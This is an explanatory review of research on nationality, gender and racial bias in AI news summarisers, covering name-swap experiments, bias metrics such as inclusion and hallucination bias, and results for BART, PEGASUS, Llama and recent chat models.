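The Wiki-Nationality dataset contains the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages for more than nine thousand people from fifteen countries, drawn from Wikipedia's lists of notable people by nationality. Each paragraph gives the person's full name and nationality. The dataset includes 994 Americans but fewer than 300 people from each African country.

They then replaced every mention of the person with the name of somebody from another country. In one biography, the French sprinter Antoine Richard becomes Naoki Tsukahara, who is still "a former athlete from France" and a five-time French champion over 100 metres. BART's summary describes him as "born in Tokyo, Japan to a Japanese father and French mother", although the article mentions neither his birthplace nor his parents.

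For each pair of countries, Ladhak and colleagues sampled 400 altered biographies and calculated a hallucination rate. If *a* is the nationality in the biography and *b* is the nationality of the person whose name they inserted, the rate is

$$H_{a,b} = \frac{\text{number of summaries that give nationality } b}{\text{number of } a \text{ biographies with a } b \text{ name}}$$

This count would miss the error if BART described a Frenchman with a Tanzanian name as Kenyan, because the name came from a Tanzanian rather than a Kenyan. The rate could therefore understate the problem for names that the model associates with the right region but the wrong country.

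Gupta, Varimalla and colleagues (2025), in *AdvSumm*, reran the test to get baselines for a debiasing method. They describe a broader count that includes any nationality different from the article's. They fine-tuned their own BART on XSum, along with Flan-T5, a version of T5 trained further to follow instructions. The table gives the percentage of summaries with a false nationality, by the origin of the inserted name. "Americas" covers the United States, Cuba and Brazil.

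| Summariser | Americas | Europe | Asia | Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART (Ladhak and colleagues) | 2.83 | 13.08 | 27.10 | 3.66 |
| PEGASUS (Ladhak and colleagues) | 0.62 | 1.37 | 4.57 | 1.60 |
| BART (Gupta and colleagues) | 0.84 | 7.55 | 13.41 | 0.92 |
| Flan-T5 (Gupta and colleagues) | 0.03 | 0.57 | 2.39 | 0.06 |

Asian names have the worst results in every row. African and American names still have low rates on the broader count, so the narrow definition is probably not the main reason their rates were low in the original study.

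The size of the problem is much less certain than the order. Two BART models fine-tuned on the same dataset differ by a factor of two for Asian names. Ladhak and colleagues downloaded a ready-made summariser, while Gupta and colleagues trained their own, so the difference may come from details such as the length of training.

The continental averages also hide a good deal. In Ladhak and colleagues' country-by-country results for BART, Korean names produced a false nationality in about 35% of summaries, Japanese and Vietnamese names in 33%, and Chinese names in only 16%. Among African names, the rate was about 10% for Nigerian ones, 2% for Kenyan ones and zero for Tanzanian ones. (The published averages are slightly lower than these figures imply, because they seem to include the unswapped combinations, where the rate is zero by definition.)

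The error rate depends on the biography as well as the name. European names produced errors in 6% of American and European biographies but in 21% of Asian and African ones. BART called the person French 51% of the time when a Japanese biography had a French name, and Japanese 42% of the time when a French biography had a Japanese name. The errors therefore affect people with European names as well as those with Asian names.

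### Why copying suppresses the error

PEGASUS makes far fewer of these mistakes than BART, and its summaries are no worse by the usual measure, ROUGE-L (38.33 against 36.38). The main difference is that PEGASUS copies more from the source text. The average word in its summaries belongs to a copied fragment of eight or nine words (a density of 8.53), compared with about two words for BART (2.04).

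The sprinter's biography shows why copying helps. A summariser that copies "is a former athlete from France" takes the country from the article. BART instead wrote "was born in", a phrase with no counterpart in the article. The article gave no birthplace, and the most likely continuation after a Japanese name is a place in Japan. PEGASUS had probably learned the same association, but copying left fewer places where it could affect the summary.

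Copying may not be the whole explanation, because PEGASUS also seems to link names to nationalities less strongly than BART does, as the next test shows. The comparison covers only two pre-trained models, which also differ in their training text and training exercise, so it cannot show how much each factor contributes.

A cleaner comparison keeps BART and changes the fine-tuning dataset. Ladhak and colleagues fine-tuned BART on CNN/DailyMail and on a collection of *New York Times* articles. Summaries in both datasets stay closer to the source than XSum's, and the false nationalities became much rarer. The rates for individual countries were mostly around 2% or below with CNN/DailyMail and below 10% with the *New York Times*.

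Training on XSum teaches a model to add information from outside the article, whether or not names are involved. The dataset's summaries are the introductory sentences that BBC journalists wrote above their articles. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) points out that a system cannot produce such sentences by copying. They also often contain facts that the rest of the article leaves out. Goyal, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Training Dynamics for Text Summarization Models*, cite estimates that around 70% of XSum's training summaries have unsupported content.

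Goyal and colleagues saved copies of BART and PEGASUS at ten points during fine-tuning. At first the summaries copied heavily from the articles. On XSum, after a tenth of the training, BART's summaries reworded as much as the journalists' did, but their factual errors kept increasing after that. BART first learned the words that the article supported, with high confidence, and learned unsupported words later. If false nationalities follow the same pattern, a summariser trained for longer would produce more of them, which might explain part of the gap between the two BART models in the table.

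### Names from outside Wikipedia

The inserted names all belonged to people with Wikipedia pages, and pre-training text often includes Wikipedia. BART might therefore have drawn on text about Naoki Tsukahara, a real Japanese athlete, rather than just on how Japanese his name sounds. Ladhak and colleagues argue that, if so, the rates should be high for every nationality, since everyone in the dataset has a page. This argument is weak because the pre-training text may contain far more about some people than others.

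Their experiment with new names is better evidence. They took German, French, Japanese, Chinese and Vietnamese names from a separate list and inserted them into the same biographies. The rate of false nationalities in the summaries was 4% for German names, 2% for French, 26% for Chinese and 32% for Vietnamese. They conclude that memorisation of individuals does not explain the pattern.

The results support this conclusion only for some countries. With Wikipedia names, the German rate was about 12% and the French rate about 18%, and most of those errors disappeared with the new list. The Japanese rate also fell, from 33% to 19%, but the Chinese rate rose from 16%. BART may well have been recognising some of the Europeans, although the new list may contain less typical names. All thirteen Vietnamese figures are identical to those in the first experiment, presumably because the names were the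 same, so they add no evidence.

Chinese and Japanese names that are less likely to belong to famous people in BART's training data still produced many errors. The gap between Asian and European names also grew. Japanese and Chinese names together averaged 24% in the first experiment and 23% in the second, while German and French names fell from 15% to about 4%.

### Testing the pre-trained model

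To test whether the association existed before fine-tuning, Ladhak and colleagues gave the pre-trained models the incomplete sentence "[Name] is a citizen of [MASK]". They had each model score every country and counted the answer as correct if the person's real country scored highest. They used the percentage of correct answers as their measure of intrinsic bias. Other wordings, such as "[Name] is from [MASK]", made little difference.

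| Origin of the name | BART | PEGASUS |
|---|---|---|
| Americas | 14.33 | 12.33 |
| Europe | 54.50 | 18.50 |
| Asia | 71.20 | 44.00 |
| Africa | 35.33 | 15.67 |

The test resembles BART's pre-training exercise more than PEGASUS's, so it may underestimate what PEGASUS has learned about names.

To compare this with the summaries, Ladhak and colleagues used Spearman's correlation, which considers only the order of the countries. If $d_i$ is the difference between country *i*'s place in the two rankings and *n* is the number of countries, then without ties

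$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

In the paper's figures, the correlation between the two lists is 0.80 for BART fine-tuned on XSum (0.83 in the text), 0.81 for PEGASUS, 0.91 for BART on CNN/DailyMail and 0.94 for BART on the *New York Times*. With fifteen countries, a correlation of 0.80 means that a country's positions in the two lists typically differ by nearly three places, and 0.94 means they differ by about one and a half.

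These correlations are strong, but fifteen points leave a lot of uncertainty. A rough 95% interval around 0.80 runs from 0.5 to 0.93, so the results don't show that the link is tighter on one dataset than another. Much of the agreement comes from the difference between continents. Within Asia, BART's test scores and error rates do not quite match, although Ladhak and colleagues describe the match as perfect. BART placed 92% of Vietnamese, 89% of Japanese, 82% of Korean and 76% of Chinese names correctly, yet Korean names produced the most errors in the summaries.

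### What the correlation proves

The name swap and the correlation support different claims. Since only the name changes between two versions of a biography, the swap shows that the name causes the false nationality. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causal Effect of Social Bias on Faithfulness Hallucinations*, used a similar design for question answering with seven mainstream large language models. They changed only attributes such as a person's gender, age or religion, and compared the mistakes in the paired versions. If *b* is the number of texts that the model gets wrong only in the version that fits a stereotype, and *c* the number it gets wrong only in the version that contradicts it, the test statistic is

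$$X = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

With 60 texts of one kind and 30 of the other, *X* is 10, well above the 3.84 needed for statistical significance. The experiments found significant effects, but the direction varied between comparisons. Like the name swap, they show that something in the input causes the error. Neither kind of experiment changes the association inside the model, so neither can show where the model learned it.

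The correlation is supposed to fill this gap, but it has the same weakness as the early classification results. Steed and colleagues also found a positive correlation at first, but for occupations it vanished once they controlled for the fine-tuning data. Ladhak and colleagues do not control for it. XSum contains many BBC stories about people with Korean names, most of whom are presumably Korean, so BART could have learned or strengthened the link between name and nationality there.

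BART appears to pick up facts of this kind during fine-tuning. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, checked 2,838 names, places, dates and other details in summaries by a BART fine-tuned on XSum. About 30% had no support in the article, but half of those were still true. For example, one summary correctly called Mr Juncker the President of the European Commission, although the article never gave his title.

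To trace these additions, they fine-tuned one BART model on XSum and another on CNN/DailyMail, and had each fill in the missing detail. For many of the true additions, the XSum model gave the right answer a high probability, while the CNN/DailyMail model gave it a very low one. Where the difference was largest, the detail appeared an average of 2.19 times in the ten most similar XSum articles and 0.77 times in the ten most similar CNN/DailyMail articles. Since both models had the same pre-training, the extra knowledge must have come from XSum.

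BART ranks the countries in much the same way whether it is fine-tuned on XSum's BBC articles, on CNN and the Daily Mail, or on the *New York Times*, which suggests that XSum is not the only source of the false nationalities. The three summarisers share a pre-trained model, but they were also all fine-tuned on English-language journalism, and all three datasets probably mention Korean names mostly in connection with Korea.

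The method in *Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution* could help to show whether the association between name and nationality came from pre-training or from XSum, though Ladhak and colleagues did not use it. BART would have predicted 17.6% of the tokens in its XSum summaries without the article, both before and after fine-tuning, such as "Khan" after "Sadiq". If the pre-trained BART, given only the words "Naoki Tsukahara was born in", already favoured Japan, the association would predate XSum.

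A more direct test is to put the association into the training data deliberately. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, did this with decoder-only models. They invented 20,000 people, each with a birth city, university, employer and other attributes, and tied these attributes to surnames. With probability ρ (here a setting of the experiment, not a correlation), the surname determined the attribute, and otherwise a random draw did. If there are *k* possible values, a person has the one that goes with their surname with probability

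$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}$$

As ρ increased, the models became more likely to give confident false answers about people they had never encountered, and these answers depended on the person's surname. Training the models to say "I don't know" about such people worked less well at high values of ρ, and models with a billion parameters did no better than those with 100 million.

The summarisation study lacks this intervention, which shows that a link between names and attributes in training text is enough to cause this kind of hallucination. The intervention does not show that the link would override correct information in a source document, because Wang and colleagues asked about strangers without providing source text.

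### Adapters and last-layer training

If the association comes from pre-training, how much of it survives might depend on how engineers adapt the model. Ladhak and colleagues compared three ways of adapting BART to XSum: full fine-tuning, adapters, and training only the decoder's last layer.

| Method | ROUGE-L | Density | Americas | Europe | Asia | Africa | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
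| Full fine-tuning | 36.38 | 2.05 | 2.83 | 13.08 | 27.10 | 3.66 | 12.87 |
| Adapters | 35.11 | 1.72 | 2.06 | 8.14 | 12.76 | 1.37 | 6.71 |
| Last layer only | 32.63 | 4.67 | 0.71 | 3.04 | 11.58 | 1.03 | 4.55 |

Adapters and last-layer training produced fewer false nationalities than full fine-tuning, although they leave most or all of the original weights untouched and so might be expected to preserve more of an inherited association. For last-layer training, copying is a likely reason, because the density more than doubled. Its summaries were also noticeably worse. The adapter result needs another explanation, because that summariser copied slightly less than the fully fine-tuned one.

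Adapters may learn less of XSum's tendency to add unsupported facts. The association would remain in the model, but the summariser would be less likely to write the kind of sentence that reveals it. This would fit Goyal and colleagues' finding that the tendency develops late in training, but nobody has tested the explanation on nationalities.

The benefit of adapters may also be smaller than it appears in the table. Each method is represented by only one model, and the adapter came from another team, which presumably used its own training settings. Gupta and colleagues' fully fine-tuned BART had an overall rate of 5.61%, lower than the 6.71% for adapters. The gap between two fully fine-tuned models can therefore be larger than the gap between full fine-tuning and adapters, and confirming that adapters help would require several runs of each method.

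Ladhak and colleagues conclude that the choice of method changes the number of errors but not their distribution across nationalities, though this is true only of the broad ranking. Asian names have the highest error rate and European names the second highest with all three methods, but African and American names swap places with adapters. The rate for Asian names is 2.1 times the rate for European names after full fine-tuning, 1.6 times after adapters and 3.8 times after last-layer training.

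Asian names accounted for about 60% of all false nationalities with full fine-tuning, 54% with adapters and 73% with last-layer training. Last-layer training cut the rate for European names by 77% but for Asian names by only 57%. A developer who looked only at the overall rate would choose last-layer training, although it leaves the largest relative gap between the two groups.

### Knowledge or bias

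In the test of the pre-trained models, a model gets a higher bias score by giving more correct answers. A model that correctly gave the nationality of everyone in Wikipedia would score 100%. Ladhak and colleagues call the association a bias because a name does not inherently belong to any nationality. They accept that it may be harmless in the pre-trained model and that such knowledge can be useful, for instance in answering questions.

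The objection to calling it bias is that most people called Naoki Tsukahara really are Japanese, and a model that had no idea of this would know less about the world. A little probability theory helps to separate the knowledge from the fault. Before reading the article, a reader might consider it far likelier that Jung Lee is Korean than French. The article should change this estimate as follows:

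$$\frac{P(\text{Korean} \mid \text{name, article})}{P(\text{French} \mid \text{name, article})} = \frac{P(\text{Korean} \mid \text{name})}{P(\text{French} \mid \text{name})} \times \frac{P(\text{article} \mid \text{Korean, name})}{P(\text{article} \mid \text{French, name})}$$

Suppose the name makes the person 200 times as likely to be Korean as French, but a writer would be 10,000 times as likely to produce this article about a French citizen as about a Korean one. The odds of Korean to French are then 200 / 10,000, or 0.02, so the person is fifty times as likely to be French. Even a strong expectation based on the name should give way to a plain statement in the text. The summariser errs by giving that statement too little weight, which could be corrected without erasing what the model has learned about names.

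This fault most affects naturalised citizens and the children of migrants. *Enriching Datasets with Demographics through Large Language Models* (2024) cites Wolfgang Panofsky, who was born in Berlin and became an American citizen in 1942. A language model correctly labelled him American, but the study attributes such successes, which made up only 0.8% of cases, to memorised facts about individuals. For someone less famous, the model has to infer nationality from the name alone.

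A French citizen with a Korean name is much more likely to be described as a foreigner in the summary than one with a Kenyan name. Ladhak and colleagues offer three possible reasons. Pre-training text may describe Asian people in stereotyped ways that tie them more closely to their ancestry. Some Asian languages belong mainly to one country, whereas Swahili is a national language in both Tanzania and Kenya. The spelling of some names may also make them easier to identify.

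The language explanation fits several of the paper's results. Cuban names almost never produced an error, and Spanish is spoken in some twenty countries. Chinese names, which are also common in Singapore and elsewhere, produced fewer errors than Japanese ones. Finnish names do not fit the explanation, because Finnish is spoken mainly in Finland but their error rate was about the same as that of German names (12%).

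Some independent evidence suggests that Asian names are easier to identify. In *NameBERT*, Ming, Shi and Hu (2026) collected 1.34 million researchers' names, labelled each with the country of the researcher's institution, and asked GPT-4o whether a sample of the labels was plausible. It accepted about 95% of the labels for East Asian countries and about 60% for African ones. The lower figure could partly reflect foreign researchers working in Africa, or GPT-4o's unfamiliarity with African names. A model trained on English text might well share that unfamiliarity.

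How easily the model links a name to a country does not fully explain the false nationalities. BART placed 35% of African names in the right country but only 14% of names from the Americas, yet the two groups had similar rates of false nationalities. A better test would choose Asian, European and African names that the pre-trained model identifies equally well and see whether the summariser still treats them differently. If it did, the stereotyping explanation would become more plausible.

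### Why generated text may show transfer more clearly than classification

Steed and colleagues found that changing the pre-trained model hardly affected the pattern of bias in an occupation classifier. If the nationalities in BART's summaries do come from pre-training, differences between summarisation and classification could explain why the results differ.

A classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels and sees many examples of each in training, so fine-tuning directly teaches it which descriptions go with which occupation. A summariser can generate any words in its vocabulary, using a decoder already pre-trained to continue sentences about people. Fine-tuning on XSum trains it to write like a BBC journalist but hardly ever corrects it on nationality, because few of the articles can be about someone whose name suggests the wrong country. An association between names and nationalities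 learned in pre-training can easily survive if fine-tuning neither contradicts nor replaces it.

The way Ladhak and colleagues measured bias also made a high correlation more likely. They tested the pre-trained model and the summariser on the same kind of question, which country goes with a name, whereas many of the classification studies used poorly matched measures. This difference in measurement may explain part of the contrast between summarisation and classification.

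Steed and colleagues' best experiment, which trained a classifier from random weights, would be difficult to repeat here. Their classifier still worked tolerably well, but a BART without pre-training would write summaries too poor for its errors to be informative. It would be more practical to continue BART's pre-training on text in which names no longer match nationalities, fine-tune it on XSum as before and count the false nationalities again. If false nationalities became much rarer, pre-training would be their main source.

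Current summarisers also add stereotyped details. AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) tested the model of about three billion parameters that summarises messages and notifications on Apple devices. The test texts included 900 short scenarios that did not make clear which person a statement applied to. The model chose a person without any basis in 15% of cases, and 72% of those choices followed a stereotype. The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted* reports that one such summary linked a Syrian student to terrorism.

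Google's Gemma 3 1B, a decoder-only model a third of the size, did this in 6% of cases, and 59% of its choices were stereotyped. About 11% of the Apple summaries contained an invented stereotype, compared with 3.5% of Gemma's. These rates cannot be compared with those for Wiki-Nationality, where the biography states the person's nationality and the summariser contradicts it.

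## Measuring gender and racial bias in news summaries

Gender bias is harder to identify than a false nationality, because a summary that names only men may be faithful to its article. To measure this bias, researchers first have to define what a fair summary would contain.

### Two standards of fairness

One possible standard is equal representation, under which men and women should appear equally often across many summaries. HELM, a large 2022 benchmark of language models, applies this standard to summaries of CNN/DailyMail and XSum articles. It counts words such as "he", "she", "father" and "aunts" and treats any departure from an even split as bias.

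In *Bias in News Summarization*, Julius Steen and Katja Markert accept that wanting an even split between groups is a valid view, but they require only that a summariser stay faithful to its articles and not make any imbalance in them worse. A summariser that always produced an even split would have to counteract that imbalance, and so would report the articles less faithfully. Under their standard, a summary of a men's football final can leave out women without counting as biased.

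Under this standard, each person in an article should have the same chance of being mentioned in the summary, whatever their gender. It does not address the effect on readers who see only faithful summaries of unbalanced news and so get an unbalanced picture of the world.

### Inclusion, hallucination and representation

Inclusion bias means that a person's group affects whether the summary mentions them. Let $p_g$ be the probability that a summary mentions a person from group *g* who appears in the article. The score compares the odds of a mention for the two groups that differ most:

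$$\text{inclusion bias} = \max_{g,h}\ \frac{p_g/(1-p_g)}{p_h/(1-p_h)} - 1$$

If a summariser mentions half of the men and 40% of the women, the odds are 1 and 0.67, their ratio is 1.5 and the score is 0.5. An unbiased summariser scores 0. Because the formula uses odds, it allows a fair comparison between summarisers that name many people and those that name few.

A cruder version needs only a list of gendered words. It uses the total variation distance, which measures how far apart two distributions *P* and *Q* are:

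$$\text{TV}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{g} |P(g)-Q(g)|$$

Here *P* is each group's share of the gendered words in the summaries, and *Q* is its share in the articles. With two groups, the distance is the absolute difference between *P* and *Q* for either group. If 70% of the gendered words are male in the summaries and 62% in the articles, the score is 0.08.

Hallucination bias concerns people named in the summary but not in the article. The formula is the same, but *Q* is now an even split because the summary added these people. With two groups, the score is the distance between the male share and one half, so it can't exceed 0.5.

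Representation bias is the broadest of the three. A summariser has it if it writes different summaries of the same story depending on whether the people in it are men or women. To detect this, Steen and Markert mask the names, make the pronouns neutral and see whether the summaries still reveal the gender. For each summary *i*, they calculate its average similarity $u_i$ to other summaries of the story with people of the same gender, and its average similarity $\bar{u}_i$ to those with the other gender. The score, called distinguishability, is

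$$\frac{2}{|S|}\sum_{i} \mathbf{1}(u_i > \bar{u}_i) - 1$$

where *S* is the set of summaries and the indicator **1** equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Random guessing scores 0 and perfect guessing scores 1. A score of 0.24 means that the comparison identifies the right gender 62% of the time. Such a difference need not harm anyone, so a high score is a reason to read the summaries more closely.

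### Why ordinary news articles mislead the measures

In CNN/DailyMail articles, 62% of the gendered words are male, compared with 74% in XSum articles. A summariser that picked sentences at random would roughly reproduce these proportions, so it would count as biased if measured against an even split.

Comparing the summaries with the articles solves only part of the problem, because gender also correlates with subject matter. Articles with mostly male words are much more likely to contain "league", "season" and "club", while those with mostly female words more often contain "husband", "baby" and "children". A summariser that writes more about sport will therefore mention more men, even if gender does not affect what it selects.

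Steen and Markert demonstrate the effect with four simple programs. "Random" picks three sentences at random, and "Lead" takes the first three. "Topic" takes six random sentences from sports articles, one from family articles and three from the rest. "Sexist" chooses the three sentences with the most male words in sports articles and the three with the most female words in family articles. The table gives the programs' word-list scores, measured first against an even split and then against the articles' own proportions.

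| Dataset and point of comparison | Random | Lead | Topic | Sexist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail, against an even split | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| CNN/DailyMail, against the articles | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| XSum, against an even split | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| XSum, against the articles | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Measured against an even split of male and female words, the sexist program looks the least biased of the four. Only 14% of the gendered words in CNN/DailyMail's sports articles are female, so the program has little room to lower that share. In the family articles the share starts at 49%, and the program raises it well above that. Overall, about 52% of the gendered words in its summaries are male, even though the summaries confine women to stories about families.

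When bias is measured relative to the articles, Random and Lead correctly score as unbiased. Topic still scores worse than Sexist because it takes more text from the sports pages. Someone who wanted equal visibility for women might well object to Topic, even though it selects for sport rather than gender.

### Rewriting the articles

The remedy is to break the link between gender and subject. Steen and Markert started with Wall Street Journal and Xinhua articles from OntoNotes, a collection in which human annotators have marked names and linked words that refer to the same person. A program then changed first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mr" to make each person read as a man or a woman, but kept the surnames. Because the annotations already showed whom each pronoun referred to, Steen and Markert did not have to rely on software that could have had its own gender bias.

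Steen and Markert made 20 versions of each of 683 articles, or 13,660 inputs. In every version, half of the people are men and half are women, and each version has a twin with the genders swapped. A female chief executive in one version is male in its twin, so men and women compete for space in the summary on equal terms. To measure representation bias, they made a second set of the same size in which everyone in an article has the same gender.

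The rewriting leaves some mismatched gendered words, such as "Chairman Diane Sasser". To test whether these affected the results, the researchers corrected them by hand in 100 articles and repeated the experiment. They report no significant effect, which is true for inclusion and hallucination. But distinguishability rose, for example from 0.10 to 0.26 in the largest Llama-2 model, perhaps because words like "chairwoman" reached the summaries and revealed the person's gender.

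### Who gets into the summary

Steen and Markert tested BART and PEGASUS, each fine-tuned on CNN/DailyMail and on XSum, and three sizes of Llama-2 chat, a decoder-only model. The table gives the models' scores and the number of invented names that the researchers' software could classify as male or female. The rate per 100 summaries is calculated from those counts.

| Summariser | Inclusion bias | Hallucination bias | Invented men / women | Invented names per 100 summaries | Distinguishability |
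|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, CNN/DailyMail | 0.02 | 0.39 | 238 / 29 | 2.0 | 0.21 |
| BART, XSum | 0.02 | 0.37 | 1,465 / 212 | 12.3 | 0.24 |
| PEGASUS, CNN/DailyMail | 0.03 | 0.38 | 170 / 24 | 1.4 | 0.15 |
| PEGASUS, XSum | 0.01 | 0.31 | 662 / 153 | 6.0 | 0.13 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.00 | 0.38 | 290 / 32 | 2.4 | 0.05 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.04 | 0.44 | 545 / 35 | 4.2 | 0.09 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.02 | 0.41 | 259 / 26 | 2.1 | 0.07 |

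There is almost no inclusion bias. A score of 0.02 means the odds of being mentioned differ by 2% between men and women. The estimate for BART on XSum is less precise because those summaries name few people. Its 95% interval runs up to 0.11, so a modest bias could have gone unnoticed.

The method detects inclusion bias when it is present. When Steen and Markert prompted the 13B Llama-2 to focus on the women in the text, its inclusion bias score rose from 0.04 to 0.71.

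News may be an unusually easy test because reporters put the main facts first, so a summariser can do well by following the order of the article without judging who matters. Steen and Markert warn that bias could be greater when the content is harder to choose, such as when a model has to combine several documents.

### Mostly male inventions

Every model produces far more invented male names than female ones. For BART on XSum, the software classified 1,465 invented names as male and 212 as female, so the male share is 1,465 / 1,677, or 0.874. Subtracting 0.5 gives the score of 0.37.

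The score doesn't measure how often a model invents people. BART's score is slightly lower, and therefore better, with XSum than with CNN/DailyMail, but the XSum version invents six times as many names, so the score alone is a poor reason to choose it.

The names also repeat often, partly because each article appears in 20 versions. Two names, Farai Sevenzo (352 times) and George W. Bush (315), make up almost half of the invented men in BART's XSum summaries. Without them, the male share would still be 79% and the score 0.29, so the skew does not depend on those two names.

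To classify a name, the software looks for a Wikipedia article with exactly that title and counts its pronouns. If there is none, it uses first names in the US census. It cannot classify most surnames that appear alone, which leaves out many mentions of "Greene" or "Obama". Steen and Markert checked 140 summaries by hand. Of the 40 names the software had flagged as invented, 13 were supported by the source article. The software had assigned a gender to only two of those 13, so the mistakes hardly affect the score.

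### Where the invented men come from

Some of the invented names come from the task data. BART fine-tuned on CNN/DailyMail often credits an article to a CNN contributor such as Bob Greene or David Frum. When fine-tuned on XSum, it tends to credit BBC contributors instead, and many of its summaries begin with a stock phrase introducing a series of letters from journalists. Both versions started from the same pre-trained BART, so the difference must come from fine-tuning. The people wrongly credited are real and often well known.

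Most of the other names belong to politicians of the late 1980s and 1990s, such as Mikhail Gorbachev, James Baker and Helmut Kohl, because the articles date from that period. A model may add a first name that the article omits. It may also restore a name that the experiment replaced, writing "James Baker" where the rewritten article has "Melissa Baker". As with the false nationalities, what the model learned in training overrides the document.

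Llama-2's inventions are nearly all of this kind. It is a general chat model, not one built to summarise a particular newspaper's articles, so its information about Gorbachev presumably comes from pre-training. The source is less clear for BART, which wrote "George W. Bush" 315 times and "George H. W. Bush" 25 times, although the elder Bush was president in 1989. Either the pre-training text or XSum's articles from the 2010s could explain this, since both probably mention the son more often.

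The age of the articles makes the scores harder to interpret. Steen and Markert compare the invented names with an even split between men and women because hallucinations add new people to the story. But a restored name belongs to someone in the original article. If most of the politicians in the originals were men, a model that restores their names will produce mostly men's names even if it is not biased towards either gender. The share of men in the unedited articles would be a better reference for these names, but the paper does not report it.

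Changing the surnames as well gives a rough idea of how much they contribute to the hallucination score. Without a familiar surname, a model is less likely to associate the article with the original person. The score fell from 0.37 to 0.29 for BART on XSum and from 0.44 to 0.32 for the 13B Llama-2. It rose slightly for the two CNN/DailyMail summarisers, which most often invent mentions of columnists unconnected with the people in the article. All the scores remain well above zero, and Steen and Markert conclude that the surnames have only a limited effect.

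### The "first woman" pattern

The distinguishability scores show that BART's summaries differ somewhat between the male and female versions of a story. GPT-3.5's ratings of how relevant each summary was to its article showed no difference in quality. To find out what did differ, Steen and Markert read the summaries of the articles with the highest distinguishability scores.

Summaries from BART fine-tuned on XSum sometimes described a woman as the first to hold a position. One called Melissa Levin the first female executive of her company, which the article did not say. The summaries contained "first woman" 12 times and "first female" 11 times, but "first man" only once and "first male" never. When an article only reports a woman's appointment, adding such a claim shifts the focus to how unusual it is for a woman to get the job.

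This is rare. Even if all 23 cases came from the roughly 6,800 summaries of all-female versions, they would amount to about one in 300. BART fine-tuned on CNN/DailyMail did not show the pattern, which suggests that it comes from XSum, where BBC journalists may often have had reason to write "first woman". But PEGASUS did not show it even when fine-tuned on XSum, so the XSum data alone does not explain it.

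### Racial bias

To measure racial bias, Steen and Markert replaced both first names and surnames with names that Americans associate with black or white people. Their list of names was short, which reduced the number of inputs to 12,240. They did not measure hallucination bias because they did not want to build a program that guesses a person's race from a name.

Six of the seven models had inclusion scores between 0.01 and 0.04. The seventh, BART on XSum, scored 0.17 (95% interval 0.08 to 0.29) and favoured people with black-associated names. If it mentioned 5% of the people with white-associated names, it would mention about 5.8% of those with black-associated names.

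Steen and Markert do not explain this result. The list is so short that a few names BART treats as especially noteworthy could produce it, and a second list would test that. The score was highest, at 0.24, when all the black-associated names were female and all the white-associated names were male, but the differences between the combinations of race and gender were not significant.

### The same measures on 2025 chat models

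In *HALF*, Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025) applied these measures to eight chat models. HALF combines twelve fairness tests into one score and gives more weight to uses where a biased answer could do more harm. The table shows part of its summarisation results. The last column, calculated from the published scores, gives the smallest number of invented names that could produce each hallucination score if that score is a simple proportion.

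| Model | Inclusion bias | Hallucination bias | Fewest names that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.048 | 0.500 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.010 | 0.450 | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.026 | 0.421 | 38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.026 | 0.379 | 33 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.056 | 0.375 | 8 |
| o4-mini | 0.088 | 0.314 | 43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.020 | 0.289 | 19 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.007 | 0.259 | 29 |

Claude's score of 0.500 is the highest possible for two groups. It means that every invented name the software could classify had the same gender, whether there was one such name or a hundred. Mekky and colleagues describe the measure as the rate of hallucinated names and conclude that Claude struggles with hallucination, but the score does not measure how often Claude invents names. They publish neither counts nor confidence intervals.

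HALF's counts of invented names are probably small, because it used only 1,366 inputs, a tenth of the original set, and asked for one-sentence summaries. The largest Llama-2 wrote much longer summaries, and at its rate 1,366 inputs would produce about 28 classifiable names. If a model invented only ten people, and each had a 90% chance of being a man, all ten would be men about 35% of the time ($0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$).

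HALF then rescales the hallucination score and the two inclusion measures according to how the model compares with the other seven, and averages the three. Claude's combined summarisation score is 0.43 out of 1, sixth of the eight models. With an average hallucination score it would have reached about 0.54, level with fourth place, so its rank may depend on a few names.

The inclusion scores are again low, but this test is weaker because Mekky and colleagues used one version of each article with men and another with women, so a model never had both genders to choose from in the same summary. Without confidence intervals, the difference between 0.007 and 0.088 could also be noise. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini score somewhat higher on the word-list measure (0.126 and 0.076), and it would be worth repeating that measurement on the full set.

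### Judging summaries by the decisions they lead to

HALF classes bias in news summaries as a mild harm, partly because readers can usually consult the original. That reason does not apply to an official who reads only the summary of an application. *Discrimination by LLMs* (Huijzer and Chen, 2025), a study done with the Dutch employment agency UWV, tested summaries of this kind.

The study used 70 short texts of about 120 words each, in which someone requests something such as a loan, a visa or a place on a course. Each text gives arguments for and against the request. The applicant was 25, 45 or 65, male or female, and from one of six backgrounds: Dutch, Turkish, Moroccan, European-American, African-American or Mexican. Some versions stated the gender and background, while in others only the name suggested them. With English and Dutch versions and seven instructions, this made 176,400 prompts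 for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

After a model had written a summary, a script masked the demographic words in it. The model then decided, from the masked summary alone, whether to approve the request. If summaries of older applicants' requests emphasised the arguments against approval, those applicants would get fewer approvals even with their age masked. Unlike word counts, this tests whether differences in wording affect decisions.

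Huijzer and Chen found almost no bias. They compared each group with 65-year-old European-American men in eight combinations of model, language and wording, which makes 64 comparisons. Only one was statistically significant, an advantage for 25-year-olds with GPT-3.5 in English. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about three. (The results section says that this applicant's background was only implied by the name, the conclusion that the text stated it.)

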